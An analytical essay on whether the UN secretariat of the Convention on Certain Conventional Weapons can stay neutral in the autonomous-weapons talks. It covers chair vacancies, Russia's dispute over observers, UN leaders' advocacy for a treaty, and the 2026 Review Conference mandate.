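The European Union (EU) pays for some of the secretariat's work. In September 2021 it adopted Council Decision 2021/1694 in support of the CCW, building on a joint action of 2007. According to UNODA, its Geneva Branch carries out the projects under the decision. They cover preparation for and follow-up to the Sixth Review Conference, efforts to attract new members, and discussions of neglected, cross-cutting and emerging issues.

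All the parties have asked the ISU to attract members, so few could object to the EU paying for more of that work. The other two strands are more sensitive. The EU's member states have their own positions at a Review Conference, and whoever pays for discussions of "under-explored" issues has some say in which issues those are. The parties approve the ISU's costs by consensus, but the EU set the purposes of these projects in its own decision. Some parties might mind that more than others, because the EU's right to speak at CCW meetings is in dispute.

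## How far a neutral secretariat can go in the autonomous weapons talks

Diplomats who call the CCW's secretariat neutral may mean that it does only what the states have asked, that it serves every state alike, or that it takes no side on whether autonomous weapons need a treaty. An office could meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it could follow its instructions exactly and still help some delegations more than others, or it could treat them all equally while its chief campaigns for one outcome.

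### Acting only on the states' mandate

In September 2025 the coordinators of all three regional groups told the ISU that they had no candidate to chair that November's Meeting. The Non-Aligned Movement, whose turn it was, nominated Ambassador Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda on 17 October, 26 days before the opening. The nomination was conditional on the Meeting being cut to one day and taking only the decisions the Convention needed to keep working in 2026. According to the United Nations final report, the parties accepted both together by silence procedure.

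The Meeting lasted 31 minutes, about a sixth of a normal three-hour sitting, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025) includes only the chair and the United States as speakers. In that half-hour, the parties approved the 2026 calendar, including the GGE's last ten days and the Review Conference, and the cost estimates for both. Without a chair, they would have needed some other way to approve these, perhaps another silence procedure.

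The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) could only pass on the groups' messages and run the written procedure. Its officers could not take the chair, or shorten the Meeting to make chairing it more attractive, since only the parties could agree to that.

The final report gives no reason for the groups' reluctance. Varella blames earlier meetings, where some states refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers or insisted on informal sessions. She writes for a group that wants a treaty, but her explanation is plausible because a chair has to handle such disputes in front of everyone.

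Filling the presidency of the Seventh Review Conference took even longer. At the November Meeting the Eastern European Group gave up its turn, and the parties offered the post to the Non-Aligned Movement. That group found nobody either, so the invitation passed to the Western group, which nominated Julien Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, on 17 June 2026. The parties endorsed him a week later. The ISU had no president to support for seven months, when one would normally have been consulting governments about the next mandate on autonomous weapons. It could prepare papers, but it had nobody in whose name it could suggest a compromise.

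The parties had assigned the post to the Non-Aligned Movement. Kafeero told the Preparatory Committee that moving it to the Western group followed the established principle of geographical rotation, but he did not mention a separate decision by the parties to move it. If there was none, their endorsement of Thöni by silence procedure probably made up for it. Kafeero then asked the committee to confirm the election in the room, which gave any state a second chance to object.

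Russia's conduct in another UN forum suggests that such care is worthwhile. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* covers the launch of a permanent UN cybersecurity body, with Nakamitsu as temporary chair. Egriselda López of El Salvador became the body's first chair, but Russia argued that UNODA had conducted an unauthorised silence procedure. If nobody has asked the office to circulate a name with a deadline for objections, it is helping to choose the chair by doing so, even though the task looks clerical. In the CCW, the ISU could at least point to a regional group's nomination.

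### Serving every state alike

The fight over observers is harder for the secretariat, because almost anything it does will suit one side. Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure covers how outside organisations take part. At the Preparatory Committee in September 2026, Russia argued that the chapter gives "non-governmental entities" no automatic right to speak in plenary. It counted regional organisations among these entities. It wanted them all to keep their speeches and working papers to their own field and not to accuse states. It complained of "accusatory, politicized statements" by observers in 2022 and 2023, presumably about its invasion of Ukraine.

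The observer whose participation was most disputed in November was the EU, which is not a party to the CCW. Austria, Germany, Italy and Sweden all told the committee that they supported the statement the EU was about to deliver. Any of them could have read it instead, so the EU's members would lose little of substance if it could not speak, and the dispute seems to be mainly about status.

The other side relies mainly on practice. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, describes letting observer organisations speak as a long-standing practice. The United Nations summary record of the Third Review Conference in 2006 supports relying on past practice. It records the conference's President announcing that the provisions on observers would apply in the same way as in the expert group that had prepared the conference.

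Some non-Western states also support observers. At the Preparatory Committee, India praised the contribution of non-governmental organisations, above all the ICRC, and Panama complained about "the reinterpretation of the rules of procedure". The United States said that international organisations, the ICRC and civil society brought "important perspectives" to the discussions. None of these remarks addresses Russia's legal point, because states can welcome observers' contributions without observers having a right to make them.

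The dispute had already disrupted two annual Meetings. In November 2023 Russia objected to the participation of observers, and the parties held the whole Meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A year later Russia refused to confirm the rules without restrictions on observers, and the parties again met informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

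Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists the speakers in that second debate. Russia spoke six times and Belarus twice. Fourteen other states also spoke, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Peru and Niger. The list doesn't include the EU or the secretariat among those who spoke before the Meeting went into informal session.

The problem did not arise at the one-day Meeting of 2025, because there was no general debate and so little for observers to speak about. The EU and the ICRC attended and submitted working papers, and Stop Killer Robots also attended.

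In September 2026 Russia agreed to confirm the rules for the Preparatory Committee based on its own understanding of Chapter 10. It said that this set no precedent and that the confirmation would be "null and void" if others ignored its conditions. Thöni took note and said that he would use his powers under the rules while upholding the rights of delegations. He then asked whether anyone objected to confirming the rules, and nobody did. He had neither accepted nor rejected Russia's reading, so each side could keep its own interpretation of what it had agreed to.

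In practice the chair applies the rules, as the President did in 2006, and the parties decide together whether to accept how the chair applies them. But the parties also confirm the rules by consensus at the start of a meeting, so a state that dislikes the usual interpretation can withhold its agreement until it gets a concession. The secretariat can tell the chair what earlier meetings did, but it has no authority to settle the meaning of Chapter 10.

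If the EU asks to speak before the chair has ruled, officials must either put it on the speakers' list, following the practice that Russia disputes, or leave it off, adopting Russia's reading. The most defensible course is probably to continue with whatever the parties last accepted, even though this usually favours the observers. Russia's conditions would put officials in a worse position, because someone would have to judge whether a speech was "politicised". Delegations already send their speeches to the UN in advance for the interpreters, so a chair might ask the secretariat to check them. Doing so would make it hard for the secretariat to claim that it serves everyone equally.

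The truce did not last until November. Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). According to *Killerroboter* (2026), in the Swiss weekly WOZ, Russia demanded a rule change to stop observers such as the EU from speaking. That demand is odd if Chapter 10 already gives observers no right to speak, but the newspaper may have simplified Russia's position.

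The UN broadcast the opening of the Preparatory Committee live in six languages, but from Tuesday the parties discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public. The ISU could still serve the parties equally in these sessions, but it could give observers and the public only as much access as the parties allowed.

### Taking no side on a treaty

The UN's leaders have openly taken a side. In 2023 the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Several delegates endorsed that call at a 2025 meeting in New York, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The UN and the ICRC again appealed for urgent rules in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 13 November the UN's human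 rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to agree on binding rules.

In a video that the secretariat played to the Preparatory Committee, Nakamitsu reminded the parties of the joint view that the Review Conference offered the clearest path to negotiations on a binding instrument, and told them, "I urge you to seize this opportunity."

Russia told the same committee that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that existing law fully applied. A few days earlier, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that American and Russian opposition raised doubts about whether the GGE would agree on anything.

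The officials who serve these states work in Nakamitsu's department, and in the same video she promised delegates the full support of her office. A sceptical government might reasonably worry that her views play a part when an ISU officer suggests wording to a chair or picks out precedents. Nobody outside can tell whether they do, and she would not have to give an order, since her staff know what she wants. This is an inference about how offices work, and the public record of the talks contains no example of it.

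Defenders of the arrangement can reply that political leadership and servicing are separate jobs. The UN Charter gives the Secretary-General a political role, and the UN's duty to service the talks should not require the Secretary-General to keep silent about weapons. The ISU's work, by contrast, reaches delegations through a chair, which limits the damage a biased draft could do, although an official could still influence which options delegations discuss first.

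The behaviour of the sceptical states is better evidence than either argument. On the morning the secretariat played Nakamitsu's video message, the United States thanked the ISU for its work, and Russia asked the parties to prioritise funding for ISU staff contracts. Neither objected to the video in its general statement. The American thanks may be ordinary courtesy. Russia's request is stronger evidence because it concerns money and because Russia was willing to accuse UNODA openly in the cybersecurity talks. It probably sees the unit as at least harmless. But a state content with slow talks also has reason to keep a small secretariat with no power over the outcome.

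The parties do not expect the same restraint from the diplomats who run their meetings as from the secretariat. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. Switzerland and Peru endorsed the written version of the statement. The parties still accepted Switzerland's Thöni as president and Peru's ambassador as chair of Main Committee II, the conference body dealing with autonomous weapons. Delegations know which country an ambassador represents and can allow for its views, but a UN official has no national position to declare.

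### The Review Conference and its mandate

On the evening of Monday 16 November, with the agenda still blocked, delegates gathered at a reception in the Palais des Nations. There Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's senior adviser on artificial intelligence and international security, showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph he had written on his phone. According to WOZ, the text would allow negotiations to begin and let states decide later whether the result should be legally or only politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann then went to the representatives of the United States and Russia.

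An ISU officer could have arranged that conversation but could not have started it with their own text, because that would have meant proposing policy to states that had not asked for it. Switzerland could make such a proposal even while its own ambassador presided.

The talks were still stuck on Friday afternoon, as the headline of Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) indicates. They ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, as Ziegler notes, but the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a mandate to do so. The parties instead gave themselves two years to elaborate an instrument, with sessions in March and from August to September 2027. They kept Wollenmann's idea of postponing the question of legal form but dropped his reference to negotiations.

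Reactions differed sharply. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a "significant step forward". In a statement quoted by Løvold, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that a majority of states favoured a binding agreement, while countries with the technology were reluctant.

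The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. The GGE had worked only on elements of an instrument, and now the parties are to draft the instrument itself, though they have still not decided whether it will be a treaty. This makes it awkward for the secretariat to name working documents. If officials called one a "draft protocol", they would be siding with the states that want a treaty, because a protocol binds those that join it, and if they called it a "draft declaration", they would be siding with the states that don't. It is probably safest to keep using "instrument" until the parties choose another term.

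### What a majority could do elsewhere

The UN General Assembly does not need consensus. *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025) records its disarmament committee working through draft resolutions and delegations explaining their votes. The New York consultations where in den Bosch presented his rolling text in 2025 took place under an Assembly resolution. The Assembly can also adopt treaties. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference in 2013, the Assembly adopted it by vote within a week.

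If a majority in the General Assembly ordered negotiations on a binding treaty, UNODA staff could openly prepare a draft without taking sides, since that would be their mandate. Russia might object to the decision, but it could not fairly accuse the staff of exceeding their instructions. In the CCW, the same work would look partisan until every party had agreed to it.

Under Article 8 of the CCW, the Secretary-General, as depositary, must convene a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree to it, even if Russia or the United States objects. The State of Palestine told the Preparatory Committee that the parties should use this procedure if the Review Conference gave no mandate to negotiate. But the majority rule covers only the calling of the conference, which would probably still work by consensus, so the same states could block the protocol there.

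Moving the talks to the Assembly also has drawbacks. Russia called discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums "counterproductive", and India warned against splitting the rules between bodies. Wollenmann told WOZ that the CCW talks were among the last multilateral processes in humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together. A majority could write a stricter treaty without those three states but could not make them join.
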